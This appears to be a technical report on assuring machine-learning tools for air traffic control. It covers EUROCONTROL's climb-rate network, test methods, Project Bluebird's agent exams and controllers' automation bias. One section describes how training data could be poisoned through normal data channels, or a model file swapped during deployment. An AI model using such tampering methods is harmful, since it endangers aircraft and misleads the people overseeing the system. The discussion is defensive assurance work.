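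The analysis requires the network to meet software assurance level (SWAL) 4, the least demanding of the four levels and the one that already applied to the surrounding systems. That may be reasonable for a traffic forecast with several later defences, but the level applies only to this use of the prediction. A centre that fed the same climb rates into a conflict detector would need to repeat the analysis.

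### What the eighteen requirements control

| Requirements | Measures | Failures they control |
|---|---|---|
| R-01, R-05 | A rate from the BADA table, with rules for when to use it | Lost or rejected predictions |
| R-02, R-03, R-04, R-10 | Error codes, checks by Curtain, and tests to set the limits | Detectably wrong predictions |
| R-09, R-11, R-12, R-17 | A response-time alarm, load tests, resource monitoring and a minimum processing speed | Late predictions and overload |
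| R-06 to R-08, R-13 to R-15 | Learning assurance, software tests, SWAL 4, recognised technology and trials on real flight plans | Plausibly wrong predictions and ordinary software faults |
| R-16, R-18 | A working connection between the network and Curtain | Predictions that never reach the trajectory |

The BADA fallback is the most useful of these measures. If the network returns nothing, Curtain can calculate the trajectory as it did before, with the old accuracy. But this works only while Curtain is running. EUROCONTROL placed the prediction software in the same process as Curtain to avoid delays, and according to EASA's account, ETFMS fails if that process fails. A crash in the prediction software could therefore disable the fallback too. R-08 calls for focused tests of TensorFlow, the software library that runs the network, and these tests should cover crashes as well as wrong outputs.

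The validity checks depend on limits that are hard to choose. Suppose BADA gives 2,000 feet a minute for a heavily loaded aircraft and the network correctly predicts 1,400. If Curtain rejects anything more than 20% from the BADA figure, it rejects the kind of correction the network is there to make. If it accepts anything from 500 to 5,000, it lets through the wrong rate of 1,500 in the earlier example. R-10 calls for tests to refine the limits, but no limit can separate every correct prediction from every wrong one.

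The prediction software could also hide a fault from these checks, because engineers can configure it to replace an invalid input with an acceptable value. An unfamiliar aircraft type might then produce a normal-looking climb rate and no error code. EASA's account lists unknown aircraft types and airports as examples of abnormal data, and states that the network's robustness "remains to be investigated".

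R-09 measures how long each prediction takes and raises an alarm if the time exceeds a set threshold. The alarm doesn't supply a climb rate, so the rules under R-05 need to specify when Curtain should stop waiting and use BADA. R-12 monitors memory, disk space and processor load. The network shares these resources with Curtain and other critical programs, so running out would affect them all, a risk accepted in assumption A-01.

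R-17 requires the network to handle up to 100 requests a second, and R-11 calls for load tests. But 300 million trajectories a day is an average of about 3,500 a second. Several copies of the process share the work, and some recalculations may not need a new climb rate, but it is unclear from R-17 whether the 100 a second applies to each copy. An assessor should settle this before accepting the load tests, because a system tested at too low a rate could still be too slow at busy times.

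Training and testing are the main safeguards against predictions that are wrong but plausible. R-15 requires a trial on real flight plans before the network enters service. In replays of three days from 2020, EUROCONTROL found average improvements of 6.1% for 10 August, 5.5% for 14 February and 4.6% for 18 December. The training data ended on 30 September, so only the December replay tested the network on a day after the training period. It showed the smallest gain, but one day is too little to show a decline.

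Trials with real data also need strict separation between the test system and the live one. London South East reported EUROCONTROL's explanation that the 2018 outage began with "an incorrect link" between the testing of new software and live operations.

The safety case is also missing a link between requirements and failures. It connects learning assurance and tests of the network to wrong flight plan data (DGM10) but not to wrong demand figures (DGM15), although the same work would help with both. Without the second link, a tester could check flight plans thoroughly and never ask how large an error in the traffic count a flow manager could tolerate.

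### Can the network be wrong about many flights at once?

Assumption A-02 is that consecutive wrong predictions for different flights cannot occur "by design". EUROCONTROL justifies this by saying that, during software development and integration testing, developers will find any such run of errors caused by "AI design issues" and then improve the model.

This is a reason to expect fewer design errors, but nothing in the design prevents a run of errors. A single network serves every flight, so two flights with similar inputs will tend to receive similar errors. Faults can also arise after testing. The prediction software uses a conversion table to turn aircraft types into numbers. If an update installed the wrong table, the network could treat every Airbus A320 as some other aircraft, even though the network had not changed.

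A fault in the training data could have the same effect. According to EASA, the developers deleted samples with climb rates above 1,000 feet a minute because they considered these probably unrealistic. Airliners routinely climb faster than that, and the deletion removed only about 0.1% of 400 million samples, so the published limit of 1,000 feet a minute is probably a mistake. If the filter had worked that way, the network would have learned only from slow climbs and would have produced underestimates for flight after flight. The test samples came from the same cleaned data, so they would not have exposed the problem.

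New traffic patterns are harder to rule out. Many of the 2020 flights in the training data took place during the pandemic, when aircraft carried fewer passengers. A fuller aircraft is heavier and climbs more slowly, but the network has no input for mass. As aircraft filled up again, the network's predictions could have become too high across many airlines at once. EUROCONTROL chose its test samples at random from the same period as the training samples, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the network would handle a later change of this kind.

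The effect on a traffic count can be large. Suppose 30 flights are due in a sector in one hour, and each has a 10% chance of a climb error that drops it from the count. If the errors are independent, the count will be three flights too low on average, and ten or more too low in only about one hour in 2,200. But if ten of the flights are A320s and the wrong conversion table drops all of them, the count will be ten too low every time that traffic appears. The average error rate over a year could be the same in both cases.

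A-02 also affects which safeguards apply. Under the safety case's rule, wrong trajectories for many flights count as a loss of availability. But most of the measures listed for that kind of loss detect slow responses or computers running out of resources, so a wrong trajectory delivered on time would not trigger them. The fallback could still help, but Curtain would first need a signal to use it.

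Assumption A-03 is that the fallback cannot fail for all flights, because it has worked in operation for years. That is fair evidence for the old calculation, but the network is not fully independent of it. The climb rate in the filed profile, one of the network's most influential inputs, appears to come from the old calculation. A wrong BADA entry could therefore cause errors in both the network and the fallback, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the problem. In its general guidance, EASA asks developers who rely on duplicate components to confirm that the components' errors are uncorrelated. That test would be sensible here.

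EUROCONTROL has made a similar argument about Maastricht's learned route predictor. In ECAC News' *Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2021), its representative Paul Bosman said the worst possible outcome was a wrong flight prediction, as with conventional systems, and concluded that the tool introduced no new failure mode. He is correct about the type of failure, but its size and the time needed to find it can differ. Conventional tools also make shared errors, since one bad entry in BADA affects every aircraft of that type, but an engineer can find and correct that entry. A network's errors may follow a combination of airline, airport and season that nobody has thought to examine.

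A better version of A-02 would allow for groups of errors but limit their size. For example, the provider might require that climb errors leave no more than two flights out of the count in any sector-hour, and that staff learn of a larger shared error within 30 minutes. The provider would use flown climbs, grouped by aircraft type and airport, as evidence. EUROCONTROL's requirements for its learned approach-spacing models already partly do this, calling for separate checks by wind, wake category and common aircraft types, and for a comparison with a physics-based model.

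### Could someone poison the training data?

In a poisoning attack, someone alters the training data so that the model malfunctions. EUROCONTROL judged that its existing precautions against this were enough. The development system was cut off from outside access, its networks were private, and all the training data came from a controlled source.

These precautions make it harder for an outsider to break in, but they don't verify the data. The archive holds flight plans from airlines and position reports from many radars, so false records could enter it through normal channels. Spoiling the predictions for all flights would mean altering a great many of the roughly 370 million samples. A single airline at one airport, for example, has far fewer records, and corrupting them would hardly change the average test score. Checking the results for each group would help catch both deliberate damage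 and accidental errors.

The assessment also stopped at the end of development and did not examine the separate process of moving the finished model into operation. Someone who could replace the model file or the conversion table during that process would not need a poisoning attack. The developers prepared the data on Microsoft's cloud service, so an assessor should ask how they kept that environment private. EASA warns that the protection of a machine-learning system may weaken faster than that of standard aviation technology, which is a reason to repeat the security assessment after the tool enters service.

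### The same method for a heading and a sector plan

| | Climb-rate prediction | Suggested heading | Sector plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts on it | Flow managers and others, through the trajectory | Tactical controller | Supervisor |
| What they do next | Compare traffic with capacity | Turn an aircraft | Assign controllers to positions |
| Time to catch an error | Often hours | A few minutes at most | Until spare staff are no longer available |
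| Most dangerous failure | A modest error shared by many flights | One believable heading that leads towards other traffic | A believable plan that leaves several sectors short of staff |

A single wrong heading can cause a loss of separation. Suppose the adviser turns an aircraft at 35,000 feet across the path of another that is climbing through 30,000 feet, and the paths cross three and a half minutes later. If the second aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, as the adviser predicts, it will be safely above the first, at 37,000 feet. If it climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, it will be at 35,250 feet, only 250 feet above. The same error of 500 feet a minute that misplaced a flight in a traffic count removes the separation between two aircraft here. The closest-approach calculation would not reveal the error, because it is in the height. The controller might notice the slow climb; if not, a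 short-term alert would leave about two minutes to act.

A lost suggestion is much less serious, as long as the controller has few enough aircraft to work out a heading unaided. A late suggestion is more dangerous than a late climb prediction. Curtain can discard a late prediction and use BADA instead, but an old heading left on the screen looks current, so a late suggestion becomes a plausible wrong one.

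*Flight Level Prediction with a Deep Feedforward*, a study of height prediction after take-off, describes the balance between missed conflicts and false alarms, which repeatedly distract controllers. The study could not yet give a rate for missed conflicts because that rate depends on how controllers work, so an analyst can't work out the chance of a missed conflict from the model's error alone. The short time available may also lead to a stricter software assurance level than the climb model's. If the level is 1 or 2, EASA's current guidance would not allow a learned component, and the provider would have to redesign the system so that conventional software performed the critical function.

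Errors in a sector plan matter mainly when the workload prediction is too low, because the supervisor may then send a team on a break or let it go home. A prediction that is too high leads the supervisor to open an unneeded position. A missing plan does less harm than a low prediction, because the supervisor can keep the present sectors or split them from experience. A plan that calls for 40 controllers on a shift of 12 is also easy to reject. The danger is greater when several sectors share a forecast error and the plan asks for one position too few in each. Comparing neighbouring sectors would not expose the error, because their forecasts would all be wrong in the same way.

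## Testing the tool before controllers rely on it

A failure analysis identifies the wrong outputs that could do harm, and testing has to show how often the tool produces them. For a learned tool, much of this work is part of learning assurance. As Werner explains, EASA uses this term for all the steps that find and correct errors in the learning process, until there is enough confidence that the model will perform as required. Engineers can check ordinary software by tracing each piece of code back to a requirement. They can't do this with a network's weights, which are set by training, so confidence has to come from the data and the tests.

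In EASA's "W-shaped" process, developers prepare and check the data, train a model and test it. They then convert the model into the version that will run in the control room and test it again, because conversion can change its outputs, for instance by rounding its weights. After that, they test the complete system as they would any other software.

EASA commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project, to find workable methods for testing the learned part. In *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing controllers' radio calls, spotting damage on aircraft and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. None of these tasks involves routing or sectors, so the results are evidence about the test methods, not about tools like the heading adviser. EASA used the first findings in Issue 02 of its guidance and expects the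 final report to support its rules on AI.

### Coverage of the operational domain

The developer needs enough examples from every part of the heading adviser's operational domain, including its limits, such as a storm with ten aircraft in the sector. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that EASA suggests, in which the developer splits each condition into ranges and counts the examples in every combination of ranges.

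The number of combinations grows quickly. Eight conditions with five ranges each give 390,625, and a year of traffic from one sector will have no examples of most of them. Some of the missing combinations cannot happen, but others are only rare, such as a strong crosswind and a shallow crossing angle in a full sector. For the rare ones, the developer has to collect or simulate more examples, or narrow the operational domain.

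A complete set of examples can still contain errors. Keane and colleagues found that the British control system sometimes records "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. Listening to every radio call would take too long, so they use radar to measure how long each pilot waited before descending, and relabel the clearance. Cleaning the data can also remove valid flights. If two aircraft share a callsign by mistake, their tracks can look like one aircraft moving impossibly fast, and a filter that deletes the combined track removes both.

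In MLEAP, Galibert and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and none of the tools they tried could isolate even a few of them. A supplier who offers a single "coverage score" should therefore have to explain what went into it.

### Independent test data

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so testers need examples that were not used in training. Radar data makes these hard to get because updates arrive about every six seconds and the traffic barely changes between them. If a developer randomly splits individual updates between training and testing, almost every test case will have a near-copy in the training set. Assigning each whole day to one set or the other avoids this, and testing on a later season also shows whether the model still works when conditions change.

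Keane and colleagues report that the developers trained the BluebirdDT simulator's model of aircraft performance on 80% of the data from July to September 2019 and tested it on the other 20%. Pepper and colleagues then measured the model's accuracy on the week starting 1 July 2019, which falls within the same period, so good results for that week are weak evidence of its accuracy on 2026 traffic.

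A test set becomes less reliable each time developers adjust the model based on its results, because the model then fits that particular test a little more closely. The provider should keep a separate test set that the developers never see and use it only for the final decision.

Generalisation bounds are mathematical limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data already used. Galibert and colleagues found that these bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures that researchers use in such bounds even gave better scores to models that did worse on new data. The bounds also rest on assumptions about data quality, so they cannot make up for a dataset with no storms in it.

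### Results for each type of traffic

Suppose the heading adviser is tested on 1,000 conflicts and gives a bad heading in 20 of them, so it is right 98% of the time. In 950 of the conflicts, the aircraft are on crossing tracks, and ten of the headings are bad, or about 1%. In the other 50, a faster aircraft is catching up with a slower one, and ten of the headings are bad, or 20%. A controller in a sector with long streams of traffic on the same route would see far more catching-up conflicts than crossing ones, so the adviser would be right much less than 98% of the time there.

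Galibert and colleagues ask how the 5% of wrong outputs are distributed in a model with 95% accuracy. The provider should choose how to group the test cases before seeing the results, because someone who chooses afterwards can usually find a grouping that makes the tool look good. The failure analysis is a good source of groups. For the adviser, they would include catching-up, crossing and head-on conflicts, common aircraft types, storms, and sectors near their traffic limit.

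Keane and colleagues plan to assess BluebirdDT in this way, with separate evidence for each manoeuvre and aircraft type. The published figures cover Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in the London centre's airspace, during descent, the hardest phase of flight to predict. The learned model's average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, 44% lower than the 1,009 for EUROCONTROL's standard BADA model. But an error of 566 feet a minute lasting two minutes would put the aircraft off its predicted height by more than the 1,000-foot vertical separation minimum.

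### Disturbed inputs

Live data is messier than test data, so testers disturb the inputs on purpose. They might delay a radar update, shift the forecast wind by 20 knots or remove a flight plan. EASA distinguishes stability under small, ordinary variations from robustness to adverse inputs such as faults, extreme cases and attacks.

The tester should check whether the new heading is safe for the actual traffic, not simply whether the advice stays the same. For the two aircraft in the earlier example, which were due to pass 4.95 miles apart, a 2% change in speed decides whether there is a conflict at all, so the advice ought to change.

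To test how a decision aid handles altered inputs, the tester must keep the real situation separate from the one the software receives. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) do this in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* for software that manages overloaded power lines. A second program, called a perturbation agent, alters the AI's inputs but leaves the simulated grid unchanged. The tester can then see how the AI's decision affects that grid.

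Their work belongs to AI4REALNET, the European project whose sector assistant uses evolutionary search. The project covers power grids, railways and air traffic. CORDIS reports that its test protocol has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. Perturbation agents simulate failures and cyberattacks in each field, and the protocol measures both robustness and resilience, which is how the system recovers afterwards. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* organises the work into two validation campaigns.

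For the sector assistant, an attack might remove 40 flights from the forecast while the simulated aircraft keep flying. The tester would record how many sectors became overloaded and how long the assistant took to return to a workable plan once the forecast was correct again. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, lists other disruptions that such a tool would face, including sudden military use of airspace, equipment failures, strikes and emergencies in flight. So far, AI4REALNET offers a test method but no evidence that the assistant would pass.

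Tests that use random disturbances can also miss the worst case, so testers should search, as an attacker would, for the smallest change that causes the most harm.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network will produce a heading even for a situation unlike any in its training data, and the heading will look normal. The tool therefore needs a monitor that detects such situations and withholds the advice.

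Checking each input against its usual range is easy but misses unusual combinations, such as heavy traffic during a storm. Keane and colleagues suggest grouping past situations into clusters and drawing a boundary around each. A live situation outside every boundary counts as unfamiliar. Storing the boundaries takes far less memory than storing tens of millions of records to compare with each new situation. However, a boundary also encloses any gap in its cluster where there are no past situations, so the monitor may accept a new situation there as familiar.

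One way to test the monitor is to train a copy of the tool on data without storm days, then give the copy storm situations and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 60%, controllers would get untested advice in the other 40%. The tester also has to count false alarms on ordinary days. If the tool makes ten suggestions an hour and the monitor wrongly rejects 2% of them, it would interrupt the controller about once every five hours, which is probably tolerable. At 20%, it would interrupt them twice an hour, and staff might ask to have it switched off.

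Reinforcement-learning agents often have a second network that estimates how much reward the agent can expect from the current situation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case about an imagined trial of a Bluebird agent, considers using a sudden drop in this estimate as a warning. But it cautions that the estimate measures expected reward, so a low value does not mean the agent will fail. The second network is also trained in the same simulator as the agent, so its estimate may be just as wrong as the agent's advice when the traffic is unfamiliar.

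Another, simpler danger in the teaching case is that the advice may become unreliable without any obvious sign if radar data has a gap or a flight plan is out of date. Keane and colleagues propose a warning whenever live data is older than a set limit, which can catch some of these faults.

### Simulating the whole tool

Tests of the model alone do not show what happens when its advice reaches aircraft. A simulation of the whole tool runs the trajectory predictor, model, monitor and display together, with simulated pilots responding to the clearances. An error can then build up over several minutes, as it would in service.

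BluebirdDT can put a tool in charge of one or more of the London centre's 32 sectors while replaying recorded traffic in the others. It runs a single sector at about 50 times real time. Its developers can also ask a large language model to write new traffic scenarios, which is useful for situations that are rare in the records. The language model places aircraft on a grid with points 20 miles apart, so testers have to confirm that the finished scenario contains the conflict they asked for.

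The simulator also needs to be tested, because a tool can look safe in a simulator that makes its task too easy. Pepper and colleagues compared simulated descents of Boeing 737-800s with real ones that they had kept out of training. The simulated descent times would have to shift by an average of 32 seconds for their distribution to match the real one. Nobody has yet set a limit for this figure, and the right limit would depend on how the simulator is used, because half a minute may not matter when counting the aircraft in a sector but could determine whether two aircraft cross safely.

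BluebirdDT does not yet support holding patterns or conditional clearances, and it treats "220 knots or greater" as exactly 220 knots. Pepper and colleagues leave radio failures and aircraft straying into the airspace to future work. Keane and colleagues say they do not yet claim to have shown that the simulator is good enough for its intended use, and they list the evidence they would need.

### What a clean run can show

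Suppose a tool runs for some hours in a realistic simulation and no aircraft lose separation. If losses occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is:

P(no losses) = e^(−λT)

The chance of seeing no losses falls to 5% when λT is about 3. If the rate were above 3/T, the probability of seeing one or more losses would be at least 95%, so statisticians call 3/T the 95% upper bound on the rate.

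| Hours without a loss | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (three 30-minute runs) | 2 an hour |
| 100 | 3 in 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours |

Three clean half-hour runs are weak evidence that a tool is safe. A tool that caused a loss of separation once an hour on average, a disastrous rate, would still have a 22% chance of completing all three runs without one.

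Showing a loss rate below one in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a loss, or 34 years of continuous operation. A single loss in that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours. One copy of BluebirdDT running at 50 times normal speed could simulate 300,000 hours in 250 days, and 100 copies could do it in less than three days, so computing time is not the main obstacle. The test would measure the loss rate for BluebirdDT's simulated aircraft, winds and pilots, and the result would apply to real traffic only to the extent that the simulation matches it.

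The calculation also assumes that the test hours resemble the operational domain and that the tool does not change. Running one exercise 1,000 times with identical aircraft and winds gives little more evidence than running it once. When the supplier retrains the model, the old version's failure-free hours count for less, because the new version may fail in different situations.

### Getting more evidence from fewer hours

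Importance sampling makes rare conditions common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Suppose one climb in 1,000 is very slow and one pilot in 100 responds very late. If the two are unrelated, they occur together in one encounter in 100,000. The tester instead makes each happen in half of the simulated encounters, so that a quarter have both. Each of these gets a weight equal to its real probability divided by its probability in the test:

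weight = (0.001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.00004

In 10,000 simulated encounters, about 2,500 have both conditions. If 500 of these end in a loss of separation, and no others do, the estimated rate is 500/10,000 × 0.00004, or two losses per million encounters. Ordinary simulation would produce an average of one such loss per 500,000 encounters.

The estimate depends on the probabilities the tester enters. If late responses actually accompany one slow climb in ten, perhaps because storms contribute to both, the true rate is ten times higher than the estimate. The method also concentrates on dangers that someone has thought of, so a failure caused by an odd combination of route and aircraft type would be no easier to find.

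A formal check proves that a statement holds for every input in some region, including those nobody has tested. For example, it might prove the network will never turn one aircraft towards another at a given distance and crossing angle, for any speed error up to 2%. One kind of check turns the network's arithmetic into constraints and searches for an input that makes the statement false. Another, called abstract interpretation, passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once and calculates a range guaranteed to contain every output. This range may be wider than the actual range of outputs, so the check can fail to prove a true statement, but it will not prove a false one.

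Galibert and colleagues found that most such proofs are local, meaning they cover a small region around particular inputs. The action-stacking agent has ten inputs, and splitting each into ten ranges would give ten billion regions to check, but its network is small enough that a broader proof may be possible. Even a broader proof would cover only the network, so if the radar position were wrong, the network's answer could still be wrong for the aircraft's actual position.

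An independent safeguard lowers the reliability that testers must demonstrate for the learned model alone. Suppose the heading adviser gives a bad heading once in 1,000 suggestions, and a separate conflict checker misses one bad heading in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, a bad heading reaches the controller once in a million suggestions. The rule of 3/T also works for counts, so demonstrating that rate by testing the combined system would take about three million suggestions with no bad heading reaching the controller. Testing the parts separately would take about 3,000 suggestions for the adviser and 3,000 deliberately bad headings for the checker.

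The saving depends entirely on the assumption that the two programs' errors are unrelated. If both use the same wind forecast, and errors in it make both fail together once in 100,000 suggestions, bad headings will get through at least ten times as often as the calculation predicts. The provider therefore has to test the two together with faults in every input they share. Werner describes a different safeguard for airborne collision avoidance, where a neural network compresses a large table of advice but loses some of its accuracy. A hybrid design called Safety Net keeps the compressed table correct. This works because the correct advice already exists in a table, but no such table exists for headings in a busy sector.

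### Machine Basic Training

None of these tests shows whether a tool controls traffic in a way a professional would accept. To assess this, Carvell and colleagues adapted the exam that NATS gives its trainees, in a scheme called Machine Basic Training.

The course for human controllers lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in an imaginary sector called Medway. British regulations set out what trainees must learn, and practical exercises can measure 39 of the objectives in NATS's version of the course. These objectives include identifying separation problems and appreciating the relative speeds of aircraft. Working controllers and instructors spent 15 workshops deciding which behaviours to expect of software. The chosen behaviours cover safety, controlling, planning and coordination, but not communication or human factors.

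Some of the omissions make the exam easier for software. An agent does not have to check that pilots have read back instructions correctly or negotiate with neighbouring sectors to resolve a conflict. It can also send instructions to several aircraft at once, whereas a controller can speak to only one pilot at a time. A pass would therefore not mean that the agent could do everything a successful trainee can.

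#### Is the exam the same in the new simulator?

A small difference in how aircraft climb could remove a conflict that an exercise was meant to contain. To check for this, Pepper and colleagues took recordings of trainees in the college's simulator, gave BluebirdDT the same clearances at the same times and compared the aircraft's positions. College instructors suggested that position errors below 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet would not change the conflicts. The researchers report that the average errors were well below both limits in all 31 practice exercises.

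In the three exam exercises, the average errors were 0.17 to 0.26 miles horizontally and 10 to 37 feet vertically. In the worst exercise, 7.9% of aircraft exceeded a limit, and staff checked these by hand to confirm that the errors had not created or removed any conflicts. This check was necessary because the limits are loose. If two aircraft are each 2.5 miles out of position in opposite directions, the distance between them can be wrong by five miles. NATS (2026) has since used a platform based on the same research to assess human trainees, which suggests it trusts the simulation for that purpose.

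#### Do instructors agree on the marks?

Carvell and colleagues tested how closely instructors agreed with each other, separately from the agents' exams. They replayed 19 scenarios of about 30 minutes each, some with a human trainee in control and some with an agent, and at least seven instructors scored each one independently. The average Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59, and Kendall's W was 0.64. Both measures equal 1 when all instructors rank the performances in the same order. Randomly shuffled scores gave much lower values, so the agreement was not due to chance. Instructors were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring people.

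The two figures measure the same agreement, since with seven raters and no ties, a Kendall's W of 0.64 implies an average Spearman correlation of 0.58. The authors call the agreement strong, but "moderate" would be a better word for a correlation of 0.59. A borderline candidate's marks could depend on who was watching. The exam partly allows for this by having an instructor write a report on each run and a certified assessor consider all the reports before giving the final grades.

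#### How Hawk and Falcon did

Hawk and Falcon each controlled three 30-minute exam exercises in January 2025, and a revised version of Hawk was tested again in August. To pass, a candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every area. Hawk uses rules and Falcon uses optimisation, so the exercises tested the assessment method rather than learned models.

| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
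|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Falcon did well on coordination because its designers had made the agreed exit level a firm constraint. Hawk missed exit levels three times in January, and the assessor wrote that Hawk's plans did not always account for the wider traffic. Its developers then changed the rules so that it identified conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed level.

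In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, NATS researcher Richard Cannon gives another reason for the January failures. The team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. Cannon concludes that the design was sound and the problem was processing power. The distinction hardly matters to a controller, who can't use a plan that takes longer to produce than the traffic allows.

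The August grades may also slightly overstate Hawk's ability. The exam exercises were supposed to be hidden, as they are for trainees, but the developers had received detailed reports on the January runs, and the retest appears to have used the same three exercises. Some of the improvement could be specific to those exercises.

Safety was the one area that Hawk still failed. The assessor's comment, which appears to describe the August version, records no loss of separation but one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. In those six cases, aircraft would not have stayed apart without further instructions. By the earlier arithmetic, 90 minutes without a loss of separation rules out only rates above about two an hour. If the six failures occur independently, their underlying rate is probably between 1.5 and 9 an hour, which is high enough to show a fault in Hawk's technique.

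Short exams are therefore useful for finding faults that recur every few minutes, as long as an expert is looking for them. If a later version shows no such faults in the same 90 minutes, they could still occur as often as twice an hour.

#### Newer results from Project Bluebird

Pepper and colleagues report that Project Bluebird has developed five mature agents, some of which use reinforcement learning, but the exam results published so far cover only Hawk and Falcon. A learned agent could take the same exam, since the instructors judge only what happens to the traffic, but its developers would find the reports harder to act on. Hawk's team could rewrite the rule behind a late climb. The developers of a learned agent would have to change the reward or the training scenarios, retrain the agent, and repeat the earlier tests to check that nothing else had got worse.

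In the latest study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) again used Hawk and Falcon. They asked controllers to think aloud while the agents ran a simulated sector. The display marked the aircraft each agent identified as relevant to its decision, and for Falcon it also showed the planned routes.

The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it at 12 knots, which gains only one mile every five minutes. It also kept an aircraft on an assigned heading long after a competent controller would have let it return to its own navigation. Neither problem would show up in a count of lost separations. The findings in this November 2026 paper are preliminary and consist of comments, not scores. They come from people who could watch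 the agents closely, and a controller with a full sector would not be free to do that.

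## Testing how controllers use the advice

The exams tested Hawk and Falcon without a controller who could follow, correct or ignore their advice. A heading adviser affects aircraft only through a controller, and controllers may search the traffic differently when they know that software is also searching it.

Suppose a controller without a tool misses 2 conflicts in 100, and a learned conflict detector misses 5 in 100. If their misses are unrelated and the controller acts on every correct alert, both will miss the same conflict only once in 1,000. But controllers may search less carefully when the tool seems reliable. If they find only 60% of the conflicts the tool misses, instead of 98%, the pair will miss 2 in 100, the same as the controller alone. Below 60%, more conflicts will be missed with the tool than without it. Testing the model and the controller separately cannot show how many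 of the tool's misses controllers will catch when they use it.

### Four problems and how to measure them

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it omits, without enough independent checking. For example, a controller might read out a bad suggested heading or overlook a conflict because no alert appeared. Unjustified rejection is the opposite mistake of refusing good advice for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a general distrust of software.

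Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues (2022) divide it into three standard levels in *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness*. A controller first notices that two aircraft are at the same altitude, then realises that their routes cross, then works out when and where they would lose separation. A controller who has accepted ten suggested headings in a row may still see every aircraft but no longer know which turns depend on each other.

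Skill decay is the gradual loss of an ability through lack of practice.

| Problem | What the trial does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Plants a bad heading, or leaves out an alert | How many more controllers miss the danger than in the same traffic without the tool |
| Unjustified rejection | Presents the same good advice as coming from software or from a colleague | The difference in acceptance |
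| Loss of situation awareness | Hides the display and asks about the traffic, or has a simulated pilot disobey a clearance | Correct answers, or the time taken to notice |
| Skill decay | Repeats an exercise without the tool after months of using it | The change from each controller's earlier score |

Measuring automation bias requires comparing how controllers perform with and without the tool, because they also miss some dangers when working unaided. A trial lasting a day or two is too short to show skill decay.

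### The first evidence from unreliable aids

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a tool that detected conflicts between aircraft. The simulation used "Free Flight", a concept in which pilots and controllers share responsibility for decisions. In the first experiment, the tool was reliable, and it improved controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In the second, the tool was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one conflict without it. This single case shows that an inaccurate tool can make detection worse, but not how often that would happen in a normal shift.

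In a later experiment on complete automation failure, Arathi Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic control simulator with four levels of automation (General Aviation News, 2009). After the automation failed, those who had been using more of it were worse at detecting collisions. Working controllers have more habits to fall back on than people who have just learned a simulator, so the effect may be smaller in a real control centre.

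### When most alerts are false

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which ten are really in conflict. It detects 95% of real conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the safe pairs:

true alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts = 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

share of alerts that are real = 9.5 / (9.5 + 49.5) = 16%

A supplier could fairly describe this detector as 95% accurate, yet five out of six alerts are false because safe pairs are much more common than conflicts. If each alert takes 20 seconds to check, a controller spends almost 20 minutes on the 59 alerts, including 16.5 minutes on false ones.

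Controllers who learn that most alerts are false may start dismissing them after a glance. If they wrongly dismiss one real alert in ten, they will miss about one conflict, while the detector misses half a conflict on average. An alert for two aircraft that pass 40 miles apart looks plainly wrong, so it damages trust more than an alert for two that pass six miles apart, which the controller would probably have watched anyway.

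Engineers can make the detector stricter. If it wrongly flags only 0.5% of safe pairs but detects only 80% of conflicts, it gives eight true alerts and about five false ones, so about 62% of its alerts are real. But it now misses two of the ten conflicts, and a controller who has learned to trust its alerts may be less likely to look for the conflicts it misses.

Another option is likelihood alerting, in which the display shows the probability of a conflict. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls for more research into its possible benefits. The probabilities would have to be accurate for the local traffic, since a "70%" alert that is correct a third of the time would mislead controllers more than an alert that shows no probability.

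### SafeOPS and go-around predictions

In a go-around, a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. This can be dangerous on a runway that handles both arrivals and departures, because another aircraft may have just taken off in the same direction. The European project SafeOPS developed a machine-learning model that warns tower controllers of likely go-arounds.

Beller, Özer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, give the model's accuracy at three distances from the runway. Its data covered 227,044 approaches to Munich, including 646 go-arounds. At those rates, 10,000 approaches would produce the following results:

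| Distance from runway | Correct warnings | False warnings | Go-arounds without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nautical miles | 2.2 | 0.2 | 26.3 |
| 4 nautical miles | 6.0 | 0.9 | 22.5 |
| 2 nautical miles | 9.7 | 1.3 | 18.8 |

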